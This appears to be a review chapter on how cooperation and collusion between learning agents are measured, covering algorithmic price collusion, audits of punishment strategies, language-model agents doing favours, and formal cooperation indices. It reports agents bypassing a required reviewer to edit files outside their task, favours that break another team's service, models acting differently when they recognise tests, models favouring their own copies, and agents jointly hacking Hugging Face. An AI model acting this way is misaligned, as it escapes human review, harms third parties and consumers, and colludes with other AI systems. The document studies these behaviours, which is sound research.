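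In this two-seller market, each seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If a seller raises its price by 0.10 and its rival's price stays the same, the seller loses 0.09 units of sales. If the rival also raises its price by 0.10 at the same time, the seller loses only 0.03. If the two prices always move together in a program's data, the program will act as if its sales were 0.48 − 0.3p, where p is its own price. Its profit would then be p(0.48 − 0.3p), which is highest at the monopoly price of 0.80.

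The result depends on the amount of random noise in demand. When noise was large, the programs' experiments were no longer synchronized and the typical price was about 0.47. When it was small, the typical price was 0.75, and the two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 69% of simulations. In that case, each seller earned only about 81% of what it could have earned against its rival's prices. When the programs experimented at random instead, the price stayed at about 0.41 regardless of the noise.

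### Estimates that fall into step

Two programs can keep returning to high prices together even if they experiment independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this *spontaneous coupling* and explain it with a prisoner's dilemma in which C is a high price and D is a low one.

The payoffs from the first section's prisoner's dilemma show how this can happen. Two programs each store only an estimate of the payoff from C and another for D, and consider only the current round. They choose the move with the higher estimate, then shift that estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff they received. They have been playing C, but A's occasional experiments with D have brought high payoffs, and its estimate for D has just risen above the one for C.

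| Round | A's estimates for C and D | B's estimates for C and D | Moves of A and B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 and 3.10 | 3.00 and 2.90 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 2 | 3.00 and 3.29 | 2.70 and 2.90 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 3.00 and 3.06 | 2.70 and 2.71 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 3.00 and 2.85 | 2.70 and 2.54 | C, C | 3, 3 |

Once both play D, they quickly learn that mutual D earns them little. Their estimates for C hardly change because they aren't playing it, so they still reflect the time when both played C. Both therefore go back to C, in this example in the same round.

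B stopped playing C because C had just earned it nothing. It has no record of what A did. Someone who saw only the moves might still think that A had cheated, B had punished it for two rounds, and the two had then made up.

Banchio and Mantegazza find that the coupling depends on programs experimenting infrequently and learning faster about the move they are using than about the other. Programs that update their estimates for both moves equally fast learn to play D. They also prove that the same mechanism can keep prices high in a market model that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had studied.

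### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion *genuine* when the prospect of retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable, and *spurious* when prices are high only because the programs are missing a chance to earn more. By this definition, all the programs in the last two sections are colluding spuriously, and their sellers benefit each other by accident.

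The 2023 paper suggests that varying how much weight programs put on the future can help show whether the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. Programs that experimented at random and remembered the last round priced competitively when they put little weight on the future, and earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when they put a lot of weight on it. We would expect this if the prospect of later losses keeps prices up. Programs that started from inflated estimates charged high prices even when they put almost no weight on the future, so retaliation can't have been the reason.

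The forced price cut also distinguishes these cases if learning is switched off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B changes its move only because its estimates change. If a researcher froze the estimates while both programs preferred C and then forced A to play D, B would keep playing C forever. A program that responds with learning off must be using its rival's past prices.

But a response isn't necessarily a punishment. When Epivent and Lambin forced one program to *raise* its price, a price war followed, just as it does after a cut. Calvano and colleagues find this puzzling but still consider the collusion genuine, because some well-known punishment strategies also respond to higher prices, such as reverting to low prices after any surprise. Arnoud den Boer and others raised a more general objection. They showed that strategies which are neither punishment schemes nor best responses can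 produce the same drop and recovery in prices.

### An audit of the punishments

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then tested the finished strategies with learning turned off. They measured success by price instead of profit. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. Forcing one program to cut its price gave results similar to earlier ones: the rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, both prices recovered in 98% of pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92%.

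The recovery was weak evidence. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible combinations of last-round prices eventually led to the same price or repeating cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen much the same in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Neither reading follows from this fact alone, because a rule of brief punishment followed by forgiveness would also bring prices back from any starting point. Even pairs of randomly generated strategies returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

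The more serious problem for the punishment account is that undercutting can be profitable. In the standard test, the program that is forced to cut its price then returns to its learned strategy, which often lowers its price again and prolongs the price war. A seller that wanted to cheat could also choose its later prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each program's actual rival and found that it would raise long-run profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already doing the best they could in only one pair.

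This differs sharply from the 2020 paper, in which about half the sessions ended with both programs playing a best response, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only single price changes followed by a return to the old strategy. If they are right, both results can hold, because the programs can't gain from one price cut alone but could gain from a cut followed by a better strategy.

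The best plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's strategy, which a real seller wouldn't have. The threat of a price war might still deter a seller that considers only one price cut at a time. But these programs don't evaluate price cuts or threats. They charge high prices because those prices have earned well in the past, and by the end of training they have stopped trying alternatives.

The audit also gave the programs new rivals. One was a scripted seller that starts with a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price if anyone undercuts it. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut it, though a program that had learned to respect threats might not have. When the researchers paired finished programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar collapse in 2020, from a profit gain of 85% to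 about 20%, but they let the programs keep learning, and the new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

These results make it hard to describe the programs as having a disposition to cooperate. A program that charges nearly the monopoly price with one partner may price almost competitively with another partner trained in exactly the same way, so the high price depends on the particular pair.

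Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed 2 million rounds, which might have left some strategies unfinished, so they trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. The best plan still gained 10.4%, but five pairs are very few. Their results also cover only one simple learning method in one market, and other programs seem to learn to punish. The program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which uses the same learning method, learned to punish a rival that undercuts it by charging the lowest competitive price for one round and then stopping. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a recognisable form of high pricing among programs with neural networks. However, its framework was meant to produce a reward-and-punishment pattern, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

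A forced price cut can show that a program reacts to its rival's prices and that one particular cut wouldn't raise profits, but it can't show that no other cut would, or that the program learned its reaction because the reaction deterred its rival. To test whether deterrence explains the reaction, a researcher could train programs against rivals whose prices never respond to retaliation. If the programs still learned to lower their prices after a rival's cut, deterrence would be a poor explanation.

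Some high prices may be neither genuine nor spurious in the 2023 sense. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues argue that prices can stay high without threats even when each seller uses a sensible method to maximise its own revenue. They therefore question the usual assumption that high prices need either threats or a seller that fails to optimise.

### Petrol stations and online sellers

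Researchers studying real markets usually have only the prices. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found evidence that pricing algorithms may have raised prices at German petrol stations, and Musolff found similar evidence on Amazon. Calvano and colleagues (2023) note that such studies typically can't identify the mechanism behind any increase.

Suppose that two petrol stations in a town adopt pricing software and their margins rise from 8 to 10 cents a litre. The software may be better at predicting when drivers will pay more. It may retaliate against price cuts, or the two programs may have settled on higher prices without retaliation. A comparison with stations that have no local rival would help test the first explanation, because better prediction should raise margins there too. To tell the other two apart, a researcher would need something like a forced price cut, but researchers can't normally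 set a station's prices.

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of correlated experiments in Amazon prices that other researchers had collected every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. They compared the prices of the top two sellers for each of 830 products. These prices were almost unrelated for many products and moved almost perfectly together for many others. As their simulations predict, prices moved together more, and were higher relative to other sellers' prices, for products with the steadiest demand.

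However, they could observe neither the sellers' costs nor their software, and had to estimate how steady demand was from the flow of new customer reviews. Two sellers with the same supplier might well change their prices together without any algorithm. The earlier researchers had identified some sellers that seemed to use software to track competitors' prices. Pairs in which both sellers seemed to do so had a typical correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.54 for pairs in which neither did. This shows how little can be inferred about sellers' software from a correlation, but it doesn't refute the theory, which concerns programs that ignore their competitors.

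It is also unclear how many sellers use programs like the simulated ones. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that the learning method used in most of these simulations is particularly widespread in real pricing.

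### Why the law asks for more than matching prices

Two petrol stations may independently raise their prices on the same morning because wholesale petrol has become more expensive, or one may follow the other's increase without any agreement between them. Matching prices therefore don't by themselves prove an unlawful agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes coordination without communication as generally lawful, including high prices set by programs that never communicate. It also notes that the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have fitted the usual model of an agreement.

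The economist Harrington argues that this approach made sense for people because a human seller's strategy is hard to know. A program's strategy is in its code, so an investigator can in principle examine it. He proposes banning certain pricing algorithms that support high prices, whether or not the sellers agreed to anything. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them in a simulated market.

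Such tests would have to include the program's actual rivals. Most of the programs in the 2026 audit would have looked fairly competitive if tested only against unfamiliar programs. A ban on punishment would also miss many high prices. *Learning to Charge More* proves that, in its model, programs can reach high prices without punishment and that these prices can last for ever.

Customers pay the same whether the collusion is spurious or the programs have learned to retaliate. Measuring prices and profits is reasonable if an authority only wants to know whether customers are being overcharged, but the mechanism matters when it chooses a remedy. More random experimentation should help against spurious collusion but might do little against programs that have learned to retaliate. Breaking up pairs of programs should lower prices at first in either case, though programs that continue to learn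 may soon raise them again.

### When the seller's program is a language model

Language models that set prices would make these tests harder to interpret. A model trained on text about cartels and price wars could keep its price high from the first round, without hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error. Its behaviour might depend more on its instructions about profit than on anything its rival has done.

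Rival sellers might also use the same model. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may use copies of the same software to act for them. They describe an argument that a program facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. Two copies could keep prices high by this reasoning, or simply because they respond alike to similar instructions, without needing to threaten each other.

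For the same reason, two copies of a model aren't independent, even if they have never interacted. If prices stayed high when a researcher first paired them, each copy might already have a collusive strategy, or the two might merely process the situation in the same way. A better test would pair the model with a different one, force the rival's price up as well as down, and vary the instructions. Even a model that explained its prices as a response to competition would need this testing, because its explanation might not describe what determined the prices.

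## Language-model agents that help one another

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, that work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Alice needs a change to a settings file that only Bob can edit. Such changes are supposed to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable, so Bob makes the change directly. Nobody told Bob to help, and Bob gets no reward for it.

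Bob's edit has several possible explanations, and each suggests a different test.

| Possible reason for the edit | Change that would test it |
|---|---|
| Concern for Alice | Make the edit useless to Alice |
| Following instructions, including a general instruction to be helpful | Tell Bob to work only on its own task |
| Expecting something in return | Make it clear that Alice can never return the favour |
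| Imitating helpful colleagues in human writing | Present the same choice in an unfamiliar form |
| Recognising a test and doing what looks best | Remove the signs that it is a test |
| Treating a copy as part of the same self | Replace Alice with a different model |

If Bob stops helping after one of these changes, that supports the explanation but rarely proves it. For example, a colleague who cares about Alice might also obey an order to stick to their own work. Several of the explanations could also be true at once.

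Researchers who build simulated predators know exactly what the predators were rewarded for. But a language model learns from a vast amount of human text before anyone trains it to be useful, so its training history helps much less in choosing between these explanations.

### Why simple games predict little

Many researchers have put language models into prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation gives four reasons why cooperative play there doesn't tell us how agents will behave in real use:

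- The games are too simple. More complex scenarios are closer to real use, but they make it hard to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability.
- Models are very sensitive to context. A new story around a game can change their choices even if the payoffs stay the same. The classic games probably also appear in their training data.
- Current agents aren't very strategic. If a model plays C because it hasn't worked out that D pays more, its cooperation may give false reassurance about more capable models.
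- A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a bare prisoner's dilemma looks very unlike the work that agents normally do.

The third reason may already be weakening. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. Its extra cooperation may well have reflected confusion more than a wish to help.

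Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar their decisions were to their partner's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models never played C at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always played C at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 played C 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting at higher scores. These rates are rough because each is based on ten samples.

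A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate with a near-copy. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, the player might think that its partner will make the same choice with probability s and will otherwise play D whatever the player does. C then earns 3s on average and D earns 1, so C is better when s is above one third. If the player instead thinks that its partner will otherwise make the opposite choice, D earns s + 5(1 − s), and C is better only when s is above about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning, since choosing C doesn't cause the partner to choose it.

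The models' written reasoning mostly follows this pattern. Kundu and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons, and found that the player's own payoff was an important reason for every model, while the welfare of both players rarely came up. So a model that always plays C with a near-copy may be pursuing its own payoff. Gemini and Claude even responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

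### Measuring the parts of cooperation

Tilli proposes to study the properties that make up cooperative behaviour instead of scoring whole scenarios. This requires research on how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and research that measures to what extent a given agent has it. She lists 27 properties in five clusters.

| Cluster | An example of what to measure |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Whether the agent benefits others at a material cost to itself |
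| Modelling itself and others | Whether it can predict how others will respond |
| Communication and commitments | Whether it keeps commitments even at a cost |
| Social norms | Whether it follows the norms it identifies |
| Strategy | Whether it looks for changes that help someone and hurt nobody |

Some of these properties are capabilities and others are tendencies. An agent that can deceive others doesn't necessarily tend to do so. Tilli doesn't claim that every property on the list is desirable, since a property's desirability depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent.

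A researcher can test one property with many different tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effect of a particular wording. Some of the tasks may also be hard to recognise as tests. Simulated scenarios would still be useful for checking predictions, such as whether agents that keep commitments will share a resource for longer when put together.

Tilli acknowledges that the results may depend on how researchers define the properties, and that an important one might be missing. Breaking cooperation into parts also leaves an agent's motive unclear. An agent that gives up some of its own material payoff to help another might care about the recipient or might be obeying an instruction. Tilli makes a similar distinction between agents that follow norms to avoid the consequences of breaking them and agents that follow them without such calculation. She also warns that current models' tendencies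 come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so they may be weak evidence about future agents trained for other purposes.

### What a contest for mutual gains lets through

The Concordia contest run by Smith and colleagues avoids some weaknesses of simple games by testing agents in varied settings with unfamiliar partners. Agents might haggle over fruit, choose a pub with friends when one pub may be closed, or negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the same small language model.

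The organisers tested each agent in "resident" scenarios, where most of the players were copies of it, and in "visitor" scenarios, where most were strangers. An agent that cooperates only with its own copies could do well as a resident and badly as a visitor. The visitor scenarios could therefore expose a weakness like that of the pricing programs, which mostly stopped charging high prices when they met a new partner.

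The settings are meant to exclude harmony, and some of the final scenarios also included partners who offered no chance of mutual gain, which puts an agent that cooperates with everyone at a disadvantage. But the contest can't measure altruism, because an agent that helps others and ends up worse off hasn't achieved a mutual gain.

Like the clever egoist, agents that cooperate because their designers told them to can do well in the contest. The teams knew how the organisers would score the agents and could write the agents' instructions accordingly. The contest can also reward gains at someone else's expense. In one setting, workers win higher wages from their boss if enough of them strike.

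The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers called the "rational agent". The best agents differed from this baseline mainly in their ability to persuade others, so a kind agent that was bad at persuasion could score poorly. Before the contest began, Smith and colleagues had labelled the abilities that each scenario required, which is close to what Tilli recommends. But the contest took place in 2024 with a model that sometimes produced meaningless output, so its scores are weak evidence about today's agents.

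### Favours that bypass the reviewer

Choudhury and colleagues counted how often agents like Bob actually help. They define a favour as a completed change, made without review and outside the helper's own task, that the other agent's task needs. An offer or a failed attempt doesn't count. They distinguish three types:

- A *solicited* favour follows a direct request to the helper.
- A *volunteered* favour follows a request that the other agent sent only to the reviewer.
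- A *spontaneous* favour follows no relevant request at all.

In the researchers' main benchmark, four recent models worked in small, artificial code repositories. Each run had twelve tasks, and the reviewer was available only for the first two. Across the models, favours occurred in 58.8% of runs and 46.9% of the tasks without a reviewer. When the researchers adapted *CooperBench*, which uses real code, to the same workflow, favours occurred in 95% of runs and 69.8% of tasks.

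About half the favours in the main benchmark were solicited and half volunteered, and none were spontaneous. We might expect no spontaneous favours from agents trained to respond to requests, but their absence is weak evidence that the agents lack concern for one another, because Bob may not know what Alice needs until she asks somebody.

These agents helped without a reward, whereas most of Kundu and colleagues' models defected in a single prisoner's dilemma. The two studies used different models, and a small edit may take Bob very little effort. Still, the contrast suggests that Tilli's warning also applies in reverse, in that selfish play in a simple game needn't predict selfish behaviour at work.

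Repayment is an unlikely motive, because Bob never needed anything from Alice within a run. But Alice and Bob always used the same underlying model, so the experiment can't show whether Bob would be as helpful to an agent that used a different one.

Choudhury and colleagues also changed the rules and working conditions for one model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| Default, with 15 turns per task for Bob | 86% |
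| Agents must send requests only to the reviewer | 61% |
| No shared message channel | 20% |
| Agents must do only their own task | 0% |
| Bob has 8 turns | 43% |
| Bob has 4 turns | 0% |
| Bob has 4 turns and an instruction to help | 87% |

When agents could send requests only to the reviewer, Alice stopped asking Bob, but Bob often saw the requests in the shared channel and acted on them anyway. So Bob wasn't simply obeying Alice. Bob stopped doing favours altogether when instructed to work only on its own task. A general habit of being helpful would explain both results, and so would concern for Alice combined with respect for the rules.

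### When a favour hurts somebody else

In some tasks, the obvious way for Bob to help Alice would break a service belonging to an absent team. A safe alternative always existed, but 43.7% of the favours on these tasks caused harm. The agents didn't know about the harm by default, so a harmful favour is not evidence that Bob was indifferent to the other team.

Ranking models by the number of favours they do can be misleading. In the runs whose first two tasks contained no traps, Gemini did favours on about 43% of tasks and Claude on 29%. But 75% of Gemini's favours on trap tasks caused harm, compared with none of Claude's. If those rates held on trap tasks, Gemini would do about 43 favours per 100 tasks, only 11 of them harmless, while Claude would do 29, all harmless.

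Choudhury and colleagues reduced the harm without reducing the help. In runs made up entirely of trap tasks, GPT-6 Luna did 77.5 favours per 100 tasks, 34 of them harmful. When the agents received feedback identifying which change had broken the other team's service, favours rose to 87 and harmful ones fell to 18. This suggests that at least some of the harm came from not knowing the consequences, but it doesn't show why the agents helped.

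### Helping a model with the right name

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for signs that models have *welfare regard* for one another, which they define as a disposition to consider others for their own sake when one's actions might benefit or harm them. But they say their experiments measure only *apparent* welfare regard, meaning behaviour that looks like it.

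They tested five models in seven settings. In one, an agent could comfort a subagent after a reviewer had insulted it. In another, it could give up its places in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. Averaged over the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent welfare regard 38% of the time and the others 27% to 32%. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, employs or funds all three researchers.)

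The ranking depends heavily on what counts as help. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 came last overall but were the most likely to give up places in the queue. Claude more often offered comfort, which takes an agent little more than a few words.

Cassel and colleagues also varied the name of the model that needed help. Claude gave resources 51% of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when it was Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. So the label mattered much more than how the other agent behaved. The comparison resembles the experiments in which people play with computers, although here both partners are machines.

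Claude usually gave other reasons for its choices. It justified helping agents labelled Claude as "maximizing efficiency" in 76% of sessions. When it acted selfishly towards other models, it usually said it had to focus on its own task. It rated both models as about equally capable, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its namesake for being better at the job. This is a reason for caution about the written reasoning in Kundu and colleagues' study too.

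Claude's preference for its own name could mean that it treats a copy as part of itself, trusts agents that reason as it does, or merely favours a familiar label. Grok treated other Groks worse than it treated other models, so not every model favours its own kind.

The same uncertainty arose after OpenAI's agents jointly hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and some sacrificed their own task scores for the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributed the agents' participation to "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have seen the whole group as themselves. *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* proposes self-interest as the explanation, while *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes habits learned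 in multi-agent training.

### What distress and framing change

In another experiment, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer. Cassel and colleagues wrote five versions of the peer's message that expressed increasing levels of distress. Claude stayed on its own task when the peer expressed no distress or moderate distress, but was extremely likely to help when the distress was high.

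We would expect an agent that cares about its peer to respond to the peer's distress. But we would expect the same of a model that imitates people in books and online conversations, since they also tend to respond to distress. Cassel and colleagues add that a model might simply be averse to anything that looks like distress.

The description of Claude's role also had a large effect. Claude's giving rose to the top of the range when it was told that it was responsible for how all the agents shared capacity, and fell to the bottom when it was told to focus on the service it operated. Claude might still care about other agents under both instructions, since people also behave differently in different jobs, but its behaviour in one role is weak evidence of what it would do in another.

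In fewer than 1% of the transcripts, a model mentioned that the situation might be a test. Cassel and colleagues still think that recognising a test may have influenced the models, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

### Raising the cost of helping

A volunteer at a charity may be there to help, or to impress someone they want to date. One way to find out is to move that person to another site or make the shifts longer, and see whether the volunteer keeps helping. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, use this example to argue that morally motivated help should decline less as helping becomes more demanding. The method comes from animal research, where an experimenter might require 2, 4, 8 and then 16 responses for the same reward, and record when the animal gives up.

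Mao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that learn from rewards. A tall agent could pick and eat any fruit. A short agent could eat only yellow fruit and couldn't reach the trees, so the tall agent could help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it. The researchers then put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. The wider the desert, the more eating time the tall agent lost by crossing it to help.

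The researchers had also built in different amounts of regard for the short agent. When the tall agent's recent rewards exceeded the short agent's, its reward fell by β times the difference. If it was ahead by 6, it lost 4.5 with β = 0.75, 3 with β = 0.5 and 1.5 with β = 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest β continued to help more than the middle one did, and the agent with the lowest β stopped helping. The test therefore ranked the agents' regard in the same order that the researchers had built in.

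Even so, Mao and colleagues say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. An agent might keep helping because it is bad at adjusting to costs of any kind. To rule this out, a researcher would also have to raise the cost of some morally neutral behaviour and check that the agent cuts back on it.

How much an agent will give up to help another shows how strong its motive is, but not what the motive is. Suppose an act of help is worth 10 units to the partner. One helper gives the partner's gain 0.4 of the weight it gives its own, and another is selfish but expects a favour worth 4 units in return. Both would give up at most 4 units to help. A third follows an instruction to help however much it must give up.

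| Helper | Highest cost it accepts | If the partner gains only 5 | If repayment is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives weight to the partner's gain | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Expects repayment | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Follows an instruction | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Requiring a greater sacrifice doesn't distinguish the first two helpers, and it makes the third look the most caring. The researcher also has to vary what the partner gains and whether it can repay the favour. A neutral task would help identify the third helper, which would presumably carry out any other instruction too, whatever the sacrifice.

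Choudhury and colleagues made helping a greater sacrifice for Bob when they cut his turns. An instruction to help brought the favours back even with 4 turns, so Bob was able to help in that time but seems to have had only a weak motive to do so by default. However, fewer turns also give Bob less chance to notice what Alice needs. A cleaner test would keep all 15 turns and deduct points from Bob for each favour.

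Cassel and colleagues tested Claude in a setting where it monitored conversations between agents. Claude could step in when one agent was abusing another, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. The researchers varied how many, up to 200. Claude always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose. These results cover only the three conversations, out of six, in which the number made a difference.

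Here, stepping in mainly harms the other conversations, which go unreviewed, rather than Claude. If one in twenty of them contained equally bad abuse, leaving 20 unreviewed would allow as much harm as stepping in prevented. An agent that cared about everyone would therefore stop intervening at around 20. An agent that only wanted to finish its assigned work would also become less willing to intervene as the number rose, so the decline is consistent with either motive.

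The experiment with the distressed peer comes closer to measuring sacrifice, because Claude had to abandon its own task. A researcher could vary how much of that task Claude would lose at each level of distress, and whether the help would benefit the peer. But a model that recognised the test could stop helping at whatever point would look best. It would be better if the losses varied in the course of ordinary work, for instance because some tasks happen to be nearly finished when a peer asks for help.

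## Formal measures that look beyond the group's reward

A test that makes agents give up more reward to help needs an experimenter who can change their situation. Often a researcher has only a record of what the agents did and the rewards they received. Several formulas are meant to measure cooperation from such a record. Some combine the group's reward with information about how the agents' actions fit together. Others compare what happened with what a selfish agent would have done, or estimate what the agents wanted.

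### Correlation times performance

Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, define cooperation as an attribute of coordinated actions that causes a system to perform better. They measure it with a simple product:

ψ = ρJ

J is the whole group's performance, and ρ is a non-negative correlation between the agents' actions. If the agents act independently, ρ is zero, so ψ is zero no matter how well the group does. ψ is also zero if the agents coordinate perfectly but achieve nothing, because J is then zero.

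Cuervo and Alzate base ρ on *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces your uncertainty about the others' actions. They divide it by the *entropy* of the agents' behaviour, which is your initial uncertainty about an agent's action. They tested the index on an orchard game with ten agents. As in the similar game Perolat and colleagues used, the agents can fire beams at each other. J was the average number of apples per agent.

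They trained two kinds of group, 30 times each. In the ordinary groups, agents learned only from their own apples. In the others, training also pushed each agent to increase the mutual information between its actions and its neighbours'.

| At the end of training | Ordinary groups | Groups pushed to correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | 212 | 293 |
| Equality (1 = equal shares) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
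| Average share of agents still in play | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| ψ | 3.0 | 14.5 |

The groups in the right-hand column clearly did better, because they collected more apples, shared them more evenly and removed each other less often. But ψ adds little to that evidence, because most of its increase comes from ρ, which the training was designed to raise. ψ is 4.8 times as high in those groups, and the extra apples account for a factor of about 1.4, while ρ accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

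In the ordinary groups, ψ rose from 0.02 to 3.0 during training, while the share of agents in play fell from 0.77 to 0.51. Cuervo and Alzate report that mutual information began to rise at about the time the agents started firing at each other. Two agents in a fight have to respond closely to each other, so part of the "cooperation" may have been combat.

The estimate of ρ may also be flawed because some of the measured correlation could come from the agent's own movement. An agent can't observe its neighbours' actions directly, so the program infers them from how the neighbours appear in the agent's next view. That view is centred on the agent, so when the agent steps left, its neighbours appear to shift right.

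Searle's runners are a counterexample to the index even if ρ is measured perfectly. Suppose it rains on half of all afternoons, and two strangers in the park run to the shelter whenever it rains and otherwise stay where they are. Anyone who sees one of them run knows that the other is running too. The mutual information and the entropy are both 1 bit, so ρ has its maximum value of 1. Both strangers stay dry, so J is also high. By this index they are cooperating as well as two people can, although neither has noticed the other.

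A researcher can correct for a common cause only if they know what it is. If they know about the rain, they can measure the correlation separately on wet and dry afternoons. Both strangers always run on wet afternoons and never on dry ones, so once the weather is known, one stranger's behaviour gives no further information about the other's, and the corrected index is zero.

The index also misses some cooperation. Suppose two villagers agree that each will clear the drain outside their own house every night, and both keep the agreement. Their behaviour never varies, so observing one reveals nothing new about the other, and ρ is zero even though they are cooperating.

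### What two actions achieve only in combination

Correlation measures how the agents' actions relate to each other. Another approach is to look at how the actions together relate to the result.

*Partial information decomposition* splits the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Everyday wiring can illustrate them:

- If a lamp is connected only to the left-hand switch, the left-hand switch gives *unique* information about whether the lamp is on. The right-hand switch could have unique information about something else.
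- If two thermometers hang side by side, they give *redundant* information about whether the heating is on, because either would do.
- If a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the lamp, neither switch's position alone tells you whether it is on. The two positions together tell you exactly, so all of the information is *synergistic*.

The total is the sum of four parts: two unique, one redundant and one synergistic. In a short poster from 2022, Wollstadt and Krüger propose measuring cooperation by the synergistic part, with the agents' actions as the sources and progress towards the goal as the target. The idea is that cooperation should achieve something that neither agent's contribution explains alone.

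They tested the idea in a small grid world where two agents collect food. Each agent and each item of food has a level, and an item whose level is too high for one agent can be collected only if both try at the same time. The researchers varied the share of such items from none to all. They wrote three kinds of agent. One moved at random. An egoistic one always went to the nearest food and tried to collect it, even if its level was too high for one agent. A cooperative one went to food that was close to the centre of the group and that the two agents could collect together.

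Synergy was significantly higher for the cooperative agents than for the other two kinds, and the difference was larger when more of the food required both agents. This is encouraging, but the researchers had written the agents to be cooperative or egoistic, so the result shows only that synergy can separate those particular programs. Their definition of cooperation, citing Bratman, also requires the agents to commit to working jointly, but the synergy formula has no term for commitment.

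The amount of synergy depends heavily on the task. The string-pulling experiments are a convenient example because the platform moves only if both animals pull. In the following table, each animal pulls on half of all occasions, and the target is whether the food arrives. The numbers are in bits and are split using Wollstadt and Krüger's method.

| How the animals pull | Total | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
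|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each at random, ignoring the other | 0.81 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Always both or neither | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the animals ignore each other, there is half a bit of synergy simply because the platform needs two pulls. When they coordinate perfectly, watching one of them is enough to predict whether the food will arrive, so all the information is redundant and the synergy is zero.

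Even a task that anyone can do alone may produce synergy. Two foragers who never meet, and who each find one item on a random half of all days, have a synergy of 1 bit if the target is the total number of items. This is a concern for the grid world, where the target was also a total. A synergy score therefore means little without a comparison group that faces the same task. The use of a total doesn't explain why the cooperative agents scored higher than the egoistic ones, however, since all of them were adding to a total.

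### Who hands the onion to whom

A more concrete approach is to look for particular moments at which one agent makes another's action possible. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, do this by describing each action in the style of STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. An action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can perform it, and effects, which it makes true or false. Two actions by different agents are *interdependent* if

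add(a_j) ⊆ pre(a_i)

where a_j is the earlier action, add(a_j) is what it makes true, and pre(a_i) is what the later action requires. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which makes "onion on counter" true, and another cook can then pick it up.

Because not every handover is useful, Biswas and colleagues count an interdependence as *constructive* only if it meets two further conditions. The object must become part of the goal, so handing over an onion that never ends up in a soup doesn't count. The handover also mustn't be part of a loop, which prevents two cooks from raising their score by passing the same onion back and forth.

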